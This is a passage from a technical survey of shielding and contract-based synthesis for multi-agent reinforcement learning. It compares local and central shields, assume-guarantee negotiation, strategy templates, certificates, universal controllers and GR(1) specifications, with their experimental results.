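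Contracts offer a better way to choose between the possible splits. The 2022 procedure makes a separate, arbitrary choice in each state. If one of two agents has to give way in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰ possible assignments, more than a million, which is too many to try in training. A single obligation such as "agent 2 always gives way" fixes the choice in all 20 states. Choosing between such obligations leaves few enough alternatives for a bandit algorithm to compare by their rewards.

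The doorway in Pressure Plate has the same structure as the 0/1 game. When the runner waits at an open door, it is safe for the runner to enter or for the holder to leave, but not both at once. An arbitrary split may let the holder leave and bar the runner from entering at one door but not at the other. At both doors, the contract lets the runner enter and requires the holder to stay.

How much an arbitrary split restricts the agents depends on how often they get in each other's way. On Melcer and colleagues' grid maps, two agents with five moves each averaged 23.30 safe joint actions under the central shield and 22.07 under the local ones. Neither kind of shield led to consistently higher returns. From fixed starting positions, returns under the local shields were lower on one map (82.0 against 89.0) and higher on another (86.6 against 83.3).

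In a second task, two particles with momentum had to stay close together without colliding. When the agents could see positions but not speeds, those with local shields scored 82.8 from fixed starting positions, against 70.9 with a central shield and 67.8 with none. The agents without a shield averaged 34.3 violations per 100 episodes. Melcer and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that the central shield did worse than local ones because it can change an agent's permitted actions for reasons the agent cannot observe, which makes the environment look unstable to the learner.

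On the grid maps, computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took under 30 seconds. Splitting time grows linearly with the number of pairs of shield state and observation, so computing the central shield remains the bottleneck. The raw shield for the two particles already had 170,348 states.

### Agents that see different things

The 2022 procedure assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant facts. The 2024 method drops this assumption. It lists the largest possible rectangles in each state and gives a constraint solver three rules:

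1. Choose one rectangle for each state.
2. If the chosen rectangle excludes an action for an agent, exclude that action under every observation the agent might have in that state.
3. Leave every agent at least one action under every observation.

The third rule builds the identifiability condition into the search. In the example where only agent 1 can tell the two states apart, the solver would find the solution in which agent 2 commits to a fixed action. The method always stops, but it sometimes reports failure even though a suitable shield exists, because the general problem is undecidable.

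Melcer and colleagues tested it on grids where agents see only adjacent cells unless they turn on a flashlight, which then needs time to recharge. The 2022 procedure could not produce a shield there. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, agents averaged a return of −52.4 with new shields that used only the current observation, and 57.2 with new shields that also used the previous step. Agents without a shield averaged 43.2 and had 6.9 violations per 100 episodes. Both kinds of shield were safe, but the agents could do their task only with the shields that used the previous step.

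Yang and Yoshida's local shields can use an agent's whole history of observations. The designer writes a "shield process" by hand. This short program lists which states the group may enter next, and it can branch or repeat. A compiler turns the program into a global machine that outputs the largest safe rectangle. Each agent's local machine then tracks which states of the global machine fit the agent's observations, and allows only the actions that are in the agent's mask in all of those states.

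An agent can always compute this mask because it depends only on what the agent has observed. But the mask may be empty, in which case the shield fails at runtime. Joint certification rules out empty masks in advance, but an agent may be unable to tell which mask applies.

The choice of process made a large difference in Yang and Yoshida's experiments, in which two agents moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and a view of two cells. Without a shield, both agents reached their targets in 27.3% of runs, and most of the other runs ended in a collision. A process that only required the next state to be safe prevented all collisions, but it often forced the agents to stand still, and they reached their targets in 5.1% of runs. A process with a separate branch for each combination of observations also prevented all collisions and raised the success rate to 92.9%. When the agents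 could see nothing around them, the shield with separate branches failed in 32.5% of runs, while the other shield never failed.

The designer can estimate this risk before deployment because the compiler passes the finished model to a program that computes the lowest and highest probability of failure any policy could have. But the compiler always takes the largest rectangle and does not compare rewards. In the foraging example, the largest rectangle never lets the agents lift the food, so the designer would have to notice the problem and write a process that rules that rectangle out.

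## How can a contract be computed when nobody supplies one?

Adalat and colleagues' program tests a finite list of candidate contracts, and a person has to supply the facts that appear in them. Other algorithms compute a contract directly from models of the components and their goals. If a component cannot reach its goal alone, the algorithm computes how the others must behave and makes this their obligation. Most were designed to produce one working controller per component, so their results do not always leave a learning agent a choice of actions.

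### A negotiation over a shared bus

*Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) describes its algorithm as a negotiation. The algorithm takes two finite systems, each with its own goal. Each system observes its own state and the other's outputs, but not the other's internal state.

In one example, two systems share a data bus, and each must send one packet before a deadline. If both write to the bus in the same cycle, the bus rejects both packets, and the systems may try again. Each system needs one cycle to prepare, and the deadline leaves only cycles 2 and 3 for sending.

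Neither system can guarantee success on its own, because the other might write in both cycles. Assuming only that the other system will reach its own goal doesn't help, because the two might still write in the same cycle, or each might wait for the other.

The algorithm gives each system i a contract with an assumption Aᵢ about the other system's outputs and a guarantee Gᵢ about its own behaviour. At the start, both contracts allow everything. Each round then has four steps:

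1. Check whether each system can reach its goal and keep its guarantee as long as its assumption holds. If both can, return the contracts.
2. If one of them could not do so even with the other's full cooperation, report failure.
3. Compute a restriction on system 1's outputs that would let system 0 succeed. Add it to A₀ and G₁.
4. Compute a restriction on system 0's outputs that would let system 1 succeed, including its new guarantee. Add it to A₁ and G₀.

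On the bus, this takes two rounds.

| Stage | Problem | New obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, system 0 | System 1 might write in every cycle | System 1 stays idle from cycle 3 on |
| Round 1, system 1 | Only cycle 2 is left for sending, and system 0 might write then | System 0 stays idle in cycle 2 |
| Round 2 | None: system 1 sends in cycle 2 and system 0 in cycle 3 | None |

The two systems have the same structure, so starting with system 1 would give the same contract with the roles swapped, and system 0 would send first. As in the 0/1 game, the order of computation determines which system yields to the other.

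The contracts are circular because each system relies on the other's guarantee. As in Abadi and Lamport's theorem, this circular reasoning is sound because all assumptions and guarantees are safety properties, and a system may break its guarantee only after the other system has broken the assumption it relies on. Both guarantees therefore hold for the whole run, and each system reaches its goal.

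### Why the negotiation can miss a contract

To find a restriction, the algorithm first computes the states from which a system could still reach its goal if the other system cooperated. It then forbids every output of the other system that would lead out of these states. This is enough if the goal is a safety property. For a goal such as "visit the charging station infinitely often", the other system may also have to produce a helpful output repeatedly.

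That last requirement is a liveness property, which the circular proof does not cover, so the algorithm replaces it with a stricter safety property. Whenever the system returns to a state where it needs help, the other system must produce the next helpful output in a fixed rotation. This rules out every contract in which help comes at irregular times.

There may also be more than one weakest sufficient assumption. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a system that repeatedly outputs heads or tails and fails unless the other system's next output matches. Any single fixed sequence of outputs from the other system is a sufficient assumption, because the first system can be built to match it. If the assumption allowed a second sequence, a match would no longer be guaranteed where the two sequences differ. To avoid choosing among infinitely many weakest assumptions, the algorithm keeps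 only what they all have in common. In this example they have nothing in common, so it finds no contract, although "always output heads" would work.

The algorithm also never backtracks to try a different restriction after a failure. Majumdar and colleagues suggest adding backtracking, but no extension could make the method complete, because the problem is undecidable when each system has private information. The negotiation may continue forever.

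The tool Agnes also takes a shortcut by treating a short pattern in the other system's recent outputs as enough to recognize forbidden behaviour. The resulting assumptions are stricter but need smaller automata. Agnes starts with patterns of length 1 and increases the length until it finds a contract or further increases stop changing the outcome.

The experiments covered 16 instances. Eight were versions of the bus problem with different numbers of packets and deadlines. In the other eight, one system added items to a queue and another removed them. The first could not stay idle for too long, and the second repeatedly needed a rest of a certain length. Agnes found contracts for seven of the bus instances and five of the queue instances. The other four have no contract of the restricted kind that the method looks for.

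For two bus systems with 255 and 67 states, the shortcut reduced the time from 19.0 to 0.3 seconds and the guarantee automata from 40 and 99 states to 5 and 17. In the largest instance, with 339 and 99 states, it reduced the time only from 42.3 to 15.0 seconds. According to its documentation, *Agnes* supports only two systems, with goals that combine safety with visiting certain states infinitely often.

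### Strategy templates

Some useful contracts include liveness conditions. For example, a robot may have to leave a loading point eventually, without a fixed deadline. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) computes such contracts with strategy templates.

Two components are modeled as players on a finite graph. Each vertex describes the state of both components and belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge. A strategy template is a set of local conditions on these choices.

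| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edge e | G ¬e | Never take e |
| Co-live edge e | FG ¬e | Take e only finitely often |
| Live group H of edges | GF source(H) → GF H | If the play visits starting vertices of H infinitely often, take edges of H infinitely often |

Another type of condition activates live groups only if the play visits a given set of vertices infinitely often. Adding it makes templates expressive enough for any goal in linear temporal logic.

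In their pen factory example, robot 1 has to keep bringing raw material from cell B3 to a machine in cell A1. An ordinary synthesis tool might return one fixed route between the two cells. A template only requires robot 1 to keep making progress towards each of them, so the robot can choose between routes and wait when one is blocked.

Robot 2 also fetches material from B3, and robot 1 would fail if robot 2 stayed there forever. The algorithm therefore computes two templates for robot 1's goal. The strategy template Π₁ restricts robot 1's moves. The assumption template Ψ₁ restricts robot 2's moves, here by requiring robot 2 to leave B3 again and again. The algorithm computes Π₂ and Ψ₂ for robot 2's goal in the same way. Robot 1 must then follow Π₁ and Ψ₂, and robot 2 must follow Π₂ and Ψ₁.

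### When templates conflict

Two templates for the same player may contradict each other. For instance, Ψ₁ may require player 2 to take an edge into some vertex d infinitely often, while Π₂ allows this edge only finitely often. The algorithm checks two conditions at each vertex:

- At least one outgoing edge is neither unsafe nor co-live.
- Each live group that starts there has an edge from that vertex that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

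If both conditions hold everywhere, each player has a strategy that follows its combined template. For example, the player can drop all unsafe and co-live edges and take the remaining ones in turn.

If the check fails, the algorithm adds two requirements to both players' goals. The play must stay in vertices from which the players can still achieve each goal by cooperating, and it must eventually stop visiting vertices that either goal allows only finitely often. In the example, both players now have to avoid d from some point on. The algorithm then recomputes the templates and checks again. Each conflict shrinks the part of the graph where the play can remain, so the process always ends. For a graph with n vertices, the running time is at most proportional to n⁶.

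Let Φᵢ be player i's goal together with any requirements that the algorithm has added to it, and let j be the other player. Player i's final specification then has the form

Ψⱼ ∧ (Ψᵢ → Φᵢ)

Nayak and Schmuck's obligations in the token game have the same form. The contract is sound even though it includes liveness properties, because player i can satisfy Ψⱼ whatever the other player does. Neither guarantee depends on the other, so the reasoning is not circular.

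Anand and colleagues prove that the method is also complete. It finds a contract from every vertex where the two players could satisfy both goals together, and the contract excludes no play that satisfies both goals.

### What the completeness result assumes

The result assumes that both players observe every vertex, and therefore the complete state of both components. Anand and colleagues say that the templates can also work under partial observation if each player can deduce the facts it needs, but they leave out the formal treatment. The players don't have to share their goals, but they need a common graph, which grows in the same way as the model for a central shield.

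The players also take turns. In a turn-based version of the 0/1 game, agent 2 would see agent 1's choice and could avoid (1,1) without a contract. The method therefore does not solve the action-rectangle problem, which arises when agents choose simultaneously.

Anand and colleagues tested their tool, CoSMo, on 2,357 factory mazes with two robots. They compared it with Agnes on 120 instances with simpler goals, leaving out those where Agnes crashed.

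| Outcome | CoSMo | Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that no solution exists | 1.67% | 36.67% |
| Did not finish within 300 seconds | 0% | 13.34% |

CoSMo's method is complete, so its results show that only two of the 120 instances had no solution. Agnes was typically faster when it found a solution. Agnes is also designed for a harder problem, in which each system observes only the other's outputs, so the comparison does not show that templates would do better with private information.

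They also compared CoSMo with genZiel, a central solver, on 2,244 games whose goals arrived one at a time. Negotiation made CoSMo slower when there were few goals, but it was clearly faster in a variant with five or six lasting goals and one temporary goal at a time. CoSMo can add a new goal's template to the existing ones and has to negotiate again only if they conflict.

### Certificates

Finkbeiner and Passing (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems*, avoid negotiation by searching for the programs and their guarantees at the same time. They call a guarantee a certificate. Each process i gets a strategy sᵢ and a certificate cᵢ that satisfy

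sᵢ ⊨ cᵢ ∧ (Cᵢ → φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the part of the specification that concerns process i and Cᵢ is the conjunction of all the other certificates. Each process keeps its own certificate unconditionally, so the contract is again sound without a circular proof.

In their example, two factory robots use the same crossing. They must never enter it together, and each must eventually cross after it arrives. Neither robot can ensure this alone, because whenever it enters, the other might enter too. Robot 2's certificate can be that it always gives way when both are waiting:

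G((waiting₁ ∧ waiting₂) → X ¬go₂)

Robot 1 can then enter whenever it arrives. Its own certificate must ensure that it does not block the crossing, so that robot 2 also gets its turn. The certificates do not restrict the robots' other tasks. If one of these tasks changes, an engineer can replace that robot's program without changing the other's, as long as the new program satisfies the same certificate.

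Finkbeiner and Passing prove that suitable certificates exist for every set of programs that together meet the specification. The proof uses each program's complete behaviour as its certificate, which would make the contract as complicated as the programs. Their tool therefore limits the size of the certificates. It uses a constraint solver to search within that limit, and if no solution exists, the engineer raises the limit.

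This method can handle private information, which Anand and colleagues' result does not cover. But if no suitable programs exist, raising the limits may never produce an answer. The tool searches for all the programs together, using one set of constraints, so the work cannot be divided among separate teams or computers. The tool is guaranteed to find a solution within the limits only if each process can observe everything mentioned in its part of the specification. All the test problems met this condition.

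The table gives running times in seconds for certifying synthesis, for a distributed version of the tool BoSy that does not use certificates, and for a method based on dominant strategies. The time limit was 60 minutes.

| Problem | Certificates | BoSy | Dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer with 2 senders | 2.72 | 3,012.51 | 10.53 |
| Adder for 3-bit numbers | 106.45 | over the limit | no solution |
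| Load balancer with 2 servers | 1.64 | 2.39 | no solution |
| Robots, size 10 | 48.83 | 221.16 | no solution |
| Robots, size 42 | 373.90 | over the limit | no solution |
| Latch with 7 bits | 105.69 | over the limit | 15.06 |

Certificates save the most time when each process depends on little of the others' behaviour. In the adder, each process needs only the carry bit from the previous one. In the load balancer, the certificates have to describe the processes' full behaviour, so the advantage over BoSy is small and comes only from splitting the specification. The robot problem was designed to keep the certificates small at every problem size, so it shows the method at its best.

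### Dominant strategies

A dominant strategy needs no explicit contract. It has to succeed against a behaviour of the other processes only if some other strategy would have succeeded against that same behaviour. Dominance is a stronger requirement than Brenguier and colleagues' admissibility, which lets a strategy do worse than another against some partners if it does better against others.

If every process has a dominant strategy, an engineer can compute the strategies separately. The contract's assumption is implicit, since a process may fail only where failure is unavoidable. For the 7-bit latch, this approach took about a seventh as long as using certificates.

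At the crossing, however, no dominant strategy exists. If a robot's strategy has it enter at some moment and the other robot enters at the same moment, they crash, although waiting would have been safe. If the robot never enters, it fails to cross, although it could have crossed while the other waited. The robots need an agreement about who goes first, which dominant strategies cannot provide. Finkbeiner and Passing found no independent dominant strategies for three of their six types of problem.

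### Controllers with prophecies

The methods so far need the specifications or models of all the components in advance. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) starts from the safety specification alone. It distinguishes the controller, the plant (the known system being controlled) and an unpredictable environment. The universal controller attaches a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to each possible action.

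In a small example, the controller, plant and environment each output a bit, c, p and e, at every step. The specification is

(c ↔ p) W (X ¬e)

The controller's bit must match the plant's until the environment is about to output 0. The controller has to choose c before it sees p, so no controller can work with every plant. The universal controller has these prophecies:

| Situation | Condition for c = 1 | Condition for c = 0 |
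|---|---|---|
| Bits must match | The plant now outputs 1 | The plant now outputs 0 |
| The environment has ended the requirement | None | None |
| The bits have failed to match | No plant qualifies | No plant qualifies |

In general, the prophecy for an action is the set of all plants for which some controller can start with that action and remain safe forever. It depends on the plant's future because an action that is harmless now may lead to a safety violation later. For example, assigning a task to a processor might make that processor permanently unavailable.

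A prophecy must also allow for the plant reacting differently to different inputs, so the algorithm represents each prophecy as a tree automaton, a machine that reads branching behaviour. When an engineer supplies a plant, the tool UNICON checks the prophecies against it by solving safety games and assembles a controller.

The universal controller is correct for every plant that can be controlled. It is also the most permissive, because every correct controller for such a plant satisfies its prophecies. The total computation time grows linearly with the size of the plant but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

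In tests with a robot that must avoid walls and a second robot, UNICON's running time grew much more slowly with grid size than standard synthesis's did. This advantage depends on large plants. The two approaches took about the same time on 68 problems from a synthesis competition, where the plants were small.

### Learning shorter prophecies

Exact prophecies are expensive to compute and hard to read. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, therefore learn approximate ones from example plants. Their tool, UCLEARN, works in four steps:

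1. Solve the safety game for each example plant. This shows in which plant states each action is safe.
2. For each action, learn a short formula that is true in the safe examples and false in the unsafe ones. The formulas use computation tree logic, which can refer to all possible futures or to some possible future.
3. For a new plant, use the formulas to build a controller.
4. Check the controller against the original specification. If it fails, add the new plant to the examples and learn again.

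In one example, a scheduler assigns tasks to two processors and must never overload them. From one plant, UCLEARN learned the rule that the scheduler may use any processor that is not signalling "busy". This rule fails on a plant that signals "busy" only after an overload has occurred. The check detects the failure, and a second round of learning produces formulas that refer to the overload itself.

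On the grid problems, UCLEARN was more than ten times faster than both UNICON and standard synthesis. It had learned formulas of size at most 2 from a single plant with grid size 2. On a problem with requests and grants, it was up to eight times faster than standard synthesis. The plants in these tests resembled the examples it had learned from. A plant that behaves differently can require solving the full game again, which removes most of the time saved.

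### Contracts with adjustable bounds

For systems with continuous states, a designer can fix the form of the contract and let an algorithm choose its parameters. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) does this for networks of linear systems. Each subsystem guarantees that its state and control inputs stay within certain sets, and assumes that its neighbours do the same. The sets are zonotopes, symmetric shapes made by stretching and projecting a box, and the contract's parameters determine their size.

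A simplified example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. At each step, x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + d₁, where the disturbance d₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and x₂ changes in the mirror-image way. The contract says that |x₁| ≤ r₁ and |x₂| ≤ r₂. It is correct if

0.5r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.3 ≤ r₁ and 0.5r₂ + 0.2r₁ + 0.3 ≤ r₂

Both conditions hold when r₁ = r₂ = 1. When r₁ = r₂ = 0.8, each number can reach 0.86, which is 0.06 above its bound.

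The set of correct parameters is convex, so any mixture of two correct contracts is also correct. Ghasemi and colleagues also define a potential function that adds up how far each subsystem is from keeping its part of the contract and is zero exactly when the contract is correct. This makes the contract quantitative, because a failed attempt shows how much is missing and which way to change the bounds. Each subsystem solves its own small optimization problem, and the sum of the results gives the next adjustment. The function is convex, so the search can't get stuck at an incorrect contract if a correct one of the same form exists. If the search finds none, a contract of a different form might still work.

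### Which results can serve as a shield?

A shield has to give the learning agent a set of allowed actions. The methods differ in what they return.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Negotiated safety contracts | A contract and one controller per system |
| Strategy templates | A set of strategies per player |
| Certifying synthesis | A certificate and one strategy per process |
| Dominant strategies | One strategy per process |
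| Universal controllers | A condition for every action, from which the tools extract one controller |
| Contracts with adjustable bounds | Sets of states and inputs, and one controller per subsystem |

A designer can turn a negotiated contract into shields if the systems' goals are also safety properties. For each system, the designer removes the other system's outputs that the assumption forbids, then solves the safety game for the first system's goal and guarantee. The shields are compatible because every strategy they allow satisfies the contract. Each system can compute its own mask, since the contract refers only to that system's state and to outputs it observes. The sets in Ghasemi and colleagues' contracts can be used the same way. The mask would contain every input in the guaranteed set that keeps the next state within its bounds under all assumed disturbances.

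Strategy templates come closest to a ready-made shield, but a mask can directly enforce only the ban on unsafe edges. The conditions on co-live edges and live groups are liveness properties, so no particular step requires a shield to intervene. A designer could replace these conditions with stricter ones with fixed limits. For example, the shield could allow a co-live edge at most ten times in total and force an edge from a live group at least once every twenty visits. The agent would choose freely at all other steps.

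Certificates written as temporal formulas can leave an agent free to learn. For instance, "Give way when both robots are waiting" restricts only a few moves. But Finkbeiner and Passing's tool uses deterministic certificates, which fix every output that another process can observe, so an agent bound by one could vary only its unobserved actions. An agent that has to follow a dominant strategy can't vary any of its actions.

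For a known plant, a universal controller gives the most permissive shield, which allows every action whose prophecy holds. The tools stop once they have enough actions for one working controller, so they would have to continue and collect the rest to build this shield. If the prophecies are learned, the final check would also have to cover every action the formulas allow, because checking one controller does not show that the others are safe.

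However, the plant is a fixed machine, and the method imposes no obligations on it. To treat another learning agent as part of the plant, a designer would first have to compute that agent's shield and then model the choices the shield still allows as unpredictable. The shields would then have to be computed in sequence, as in Brorholt and colleagues' method, where an agent may rely only on shields that already exist.

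## How do GR(1) specifications state assumptions about the environment, and what shield do they give?

Universal controllers and most negotiated contracts deal only with safety, but an agent's task often depends on its environment doing something repeatedly. Suppose a robot carries parcels from a hall to a room, and someone else opens and closes the door. If the door stays closed forever, no policy can deliver a parcel, so we have to assume that the door is open infinitely often. The robot's task, to be in the room infinitely often, has the same form. GR(1) specifications combine such assumptions and goals with safety rules.

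### The form of a specification

A GR(1) specification divides the variables into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. In each step, the environment sets the inputs first, and the system observes them before setting the outputs. Each side has three kinds of condition.

| Condition | Environment | System |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | θₑ: the door starts closed | θₛ: the robot starts in the hall |
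| Step by step | Gρₑ: no limits on the door here | Gρₛ: the robot enters the room only through an open door |
| Recurrence | GF a: the door is open infinitely often | GF g: the robot is in the room infinitely often |

With m recurrence assumptions and n recurrence goals, the whole specification is an implication:

(θₑ ∧ Gρₑ ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ Gρₛ ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

Designers can rewrite many other requirements in this form. "Every request eventually gets an answer" becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting", with an extra variable that records whether a request is waiting. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language based on GR(1), GR(1) covers most of the patterns that engineers commonly use. It does not cover conditional recurrence, such as the single assumption "if p happens infinitely often, so does q".

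The main reason for accepting this restriction is speed. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) solves a GR(1) game with N states in a number of symbolic steps proportional to at most m·n·N². Each symbolic step takes a set of states and computes the states from which the system can force the next state into that set. For full temporal logic, synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. The GR(1) bound is polynomial in the number of states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

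Bloem and colleagues tested synthesis on a hardware arbiter that decides which device may use a shared bus. The specification assumes that the bus is ready infinitely often and guarantees that no device keeps requesting it forever without getting it. Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 devices, about 1.5 hours for 10 and 21 hours for 12. Most of this time went into constructing a winning strategy. Shields need only the winning region, which took a small fraction of the time to find.

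### Three nested fixed points

The robot's game becomes less trivial if the hall also has a cupboard that locks permanently behind the robot. From the hall, the robot may stay, enter the cupboard, or, if the door is now open, enter the room. After a delivery, it returns to the hall in the next step. The game has five states: hall with the door closed, hall with the door open, room, cupboard with the door closed, and cupboard with the door open. The door counts as open while the robot is in the room because the robot has just come through it.

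Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the system can force the next state into S, whatever the environment does. For one assumption a and one goal g, the winning region is

νZ. μY. νX. (g ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Pre(X))

The symbol ν means that the computation starts with all states and removes some until nothing changes. The symbol μ means that it starts with the empty set and adds states. The formula accepts a state for one of these reasons:

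- g ∧ Pre(Z): the system is at its goal and can stay in the region from which it can reach the goal again.
- Pre(Y): the system can force a move closer to the goal.
- ¬a ∧ Pre(X): the assumed event is not happening now, and the system can wait. If the wait never ends, the environment has broken its assumption and the system owes nothing.

For the robot, the computation runs as follows:

1. Z contains all five states and Y is empty. X also starts with all five.
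2. The room stays in X because it is the goal. The hall and the cupboard with an open door drop out, because there the assumed event is happening and the robot is not at its goal.
3. The cupboard with a closed door drops out next, because the environment can open the door. The hall with a closed door stays. If the door remains closed, the robot waits, and if it opens, the robot enters the room. The new Y contains the room and the hall with a closed door.
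4. From the hall with an open door, the robot can force a move into Y, so this state joins Y. The cupboard states never do.
5. The new Z contains the room and both hall states. From the room the robot returns to the hall, which is in Z, so another round changes nothing.

The winning region W therefore consists of the hall and the room. With several goals, the algorithm computes one set Z per goal and links these sets in a cycle, so that the system pursues the goals in order and then starts again with the first. With several assumptions, it computes a separate waiting set X for each.

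A specification is unrealizable if the environment can choose a start from which the system cannot get into W. The environment then has a counterstrategy. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes one kind, in which the environment satisfies all its recurrence assumptions while the system misses at least one goal. For example, if a robot starts in the cupboard, the environment can use such a strategy by opening the door in every second step.

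### The shield from the winning region

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) turn this region into a shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. After the environment moves, the shield allows an action exactly when it obeys the system's step rules and the next state lies in W. Their printed formula for the shield's transitions includes only the step rules, but their proof and description also require the next state to be in W.

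An ordinary safety shield would let the robot enter the cupboard, because doing so breaks no step rule. The GR(1) shield forbids it because the robot could then never make another delivery.

Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run in the next step if the water is high, and it must be off in the next step if there is methane. No controller can obey both rules when high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. It also assumes that the water is no longer high after two steps of pumping. A typical synthesized controller runs the pump only when the water is high, but the shield also lets an agent run it at other times when there is no methane, for instance when electricity is cheap.

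As long as the environment satisfies its initial and step-by-step assumptions, the agent always has an allowed action, never breaks a step rule and never leaves W. So from every state it visits, the agent has a strategy that would achieve the recurrence goals if the recurrence assumptions also hold, but the shield does not make the agent follow it.

For example, a robot could stay in the hall forever, even if the door opens every second step. Both hall states are in W, so the shield never intervenes. An agent that receives a small penalty for each move and no reward for deliveries would learn this policy.

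### Enforcing recurrence by counting

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces recurrence goals with a shield that counts what the agent has put off. The shield works on a trained policy that gives each action a probability. It starts from a strategy template, whose unsafe, co-live and live actions correspond to the edges in the two-player games. It then replaces the policy's probability μ(a) for action a with a new weight.

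| Action a | New weight | What c counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 | – |
| Co-live (only finitely often) | μ(a) − γc | How often the agent has taken a in this state |
| In a live group | μ(a) + γc | Visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took one of its actions |
| Any other | μ(a) | – |

The parameter γ determines how strongly the shield interferes, and an operator can change it while the agent is running. The shield sets negative weights to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again.

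Suppose the robot's policy is to stay in the hall with probability 0.9 when the door is open and to enter the room with probability 0.1. Let γ be 0.1 and the threshold θ be 0.05. After ten missed chances in a row, the weights are 0.9 for staying and 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1 for entering, so the robot enters with probability 0.55. After 170 missed chances, the probability of staying would be 0.9/18 = 0.05, which the threshold removes, so the robot is certain to enter. With γ = 0.5, this happens after 34 missed chances. Once the robot enters, the count returns to zero.

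The threshold acts as a deadline for the recurrence goal, measured in missed chances, and the pressure on the agent grows as the deadline approaches. Co-live actions are also limited, since their weight is no longer positive once the agent has taken them 1/γ times.

Anand and colleagues prove that runs of the shielded policy that start in the winning region satisfy the specification. The result covers any goal that a finite automaton on infinite runs can express, including GR(1) goals. The guarantee holds for every run if the template models chance events as an opponent's moves, and with probability 1 if it models them as random. Constructing the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

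They also prove that small enough γ and θ keep the discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy, provided that every state is winning. They prove the same for the long-run average reward for goals of the form GF g, if the agent can also get from every state to every other. But they point out that in that case, any policy that gives every action a positive probability already reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1. The shield then helps by making these visits more frequent.

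The experiments measured this trade-off on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot had learned to maximize its average reward, and the shield had to make it also visit a target region infinitely often. In 189 grids the target was far from the rewards, at 70% to 90% of the grid's side length, and in 194 it was close, at 10% to 20%. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The alternative to shielding was to add randomness to the policy until the robot reached the target by chance.

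At a similar average reward, the robot visited the target far more often with the counting shield. The random alternative could not raise the frequency of visits above a very low level. A larger γ brought more visits and less reward, and both effects were stronger in the grids with distant targets. Anand and colleagues did not compare their shield with other published shields because the closest tools were not accessible. They also applied it to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield was meant to steer it onto the pad, but they show the outcome only in recordings and give no success rate.

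### Winning by making the assumption false

Like the system that never grants a request, a GR(1) system can satisfy its implication by making the environment break an assumption, and a shield built from the winning region can allow this. Suppose the robot can also wedge the closed door shut permanently. This adds a sixth state, in which the door never opens again. The new state passes the waiting test in the computation above, because the assumed event is not happening and the robot can stay where it is. The state is therefore in the winning region, and the shield allows the robot to use the wedge. The robot then never delivers another parcel but still satisfies the specification, because the assumption that the door is open infinitely often no longer holds.

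*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) argues that an agent that makes its assumption false loses its model of the world without necessarily achieving its goal. In their 2014 paper on assumptions, Bloem and colleagues list "Be Correct!" and "Cooperate!" among the aims of synthesis and find that the traditional method pursues only the first. A cooperative system would let the environment satisfy the assumptions made about it, or help it do so, wherever possible.

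In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2018) call specifications with this flaw non-well-separated. A designer can check for the flaw by replacing the system's goals with an impossible one and solving the game again. If the system still wins from some state, it can only do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption. In the robot's game, the system still wins from the wedged state.

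*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. This rules out "the signal out is eventually high", where out is the system's own output, because the system could satisfy any specification under that assumption by keeping the signal low. The requirement still allows some assumptions that a system may be able to make false. For example, "the door is open infinitely often" meets it even if the robot can wedge a closed door shut, because the environment can open the door in its first move and never close it.

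### The strict reading and the plain implication

Part of the problem disappears if the system has to keep its safety rules regardless of the recurrence assumptions. Under the plain implication, a single broken assumption of any kind excuses everything. The strict reading separates the three levels:

(θₑ → θₛ) ∧ (θₑ → G(Hρₑ → ρₛ)) ∧ ((θₑ ∧ Gρₑ) → ((GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)))

Here Hρₑ means that the environment has obeyed its step rules at every step so far. The system must obey its own step rules as long as Hρₑ holds, whether or not the recurrence assumptions hold. Like Abadi and Lamport's a ▷ g, the strict reading rejects a system that breaks its step rules before the environment does.

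Bloem and colleagues show the difference with one input bit x and one output bit y. The environment must keep x at 1, and x and y are assumed to be equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x, and y must be 0 infinitely often.

Under the plain implication, the system can win by always setting y to 0. This immediately breaks its own step rule, but x and y are then never equal, so the assumption is false, which makes the implication true. Under the strict reading, the system must keep y at 1. The environment's assumption then holds but the system's recurrence goal fails, so the specification is unrealizable. This result is more useful because it shows the designer that the system's two requirements conflict.

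Every solution under the strict reading also satisfies the plain implication, but the converse does not hold. The game with three nested fixed points uses the strict reading, which still permits wedging the door because that breaks no step rule. Under this reading, a shield cannot break the safety rules just because a recurrence assumption fails, but it can still make that assumption fail.

### Keeping the assumption possible

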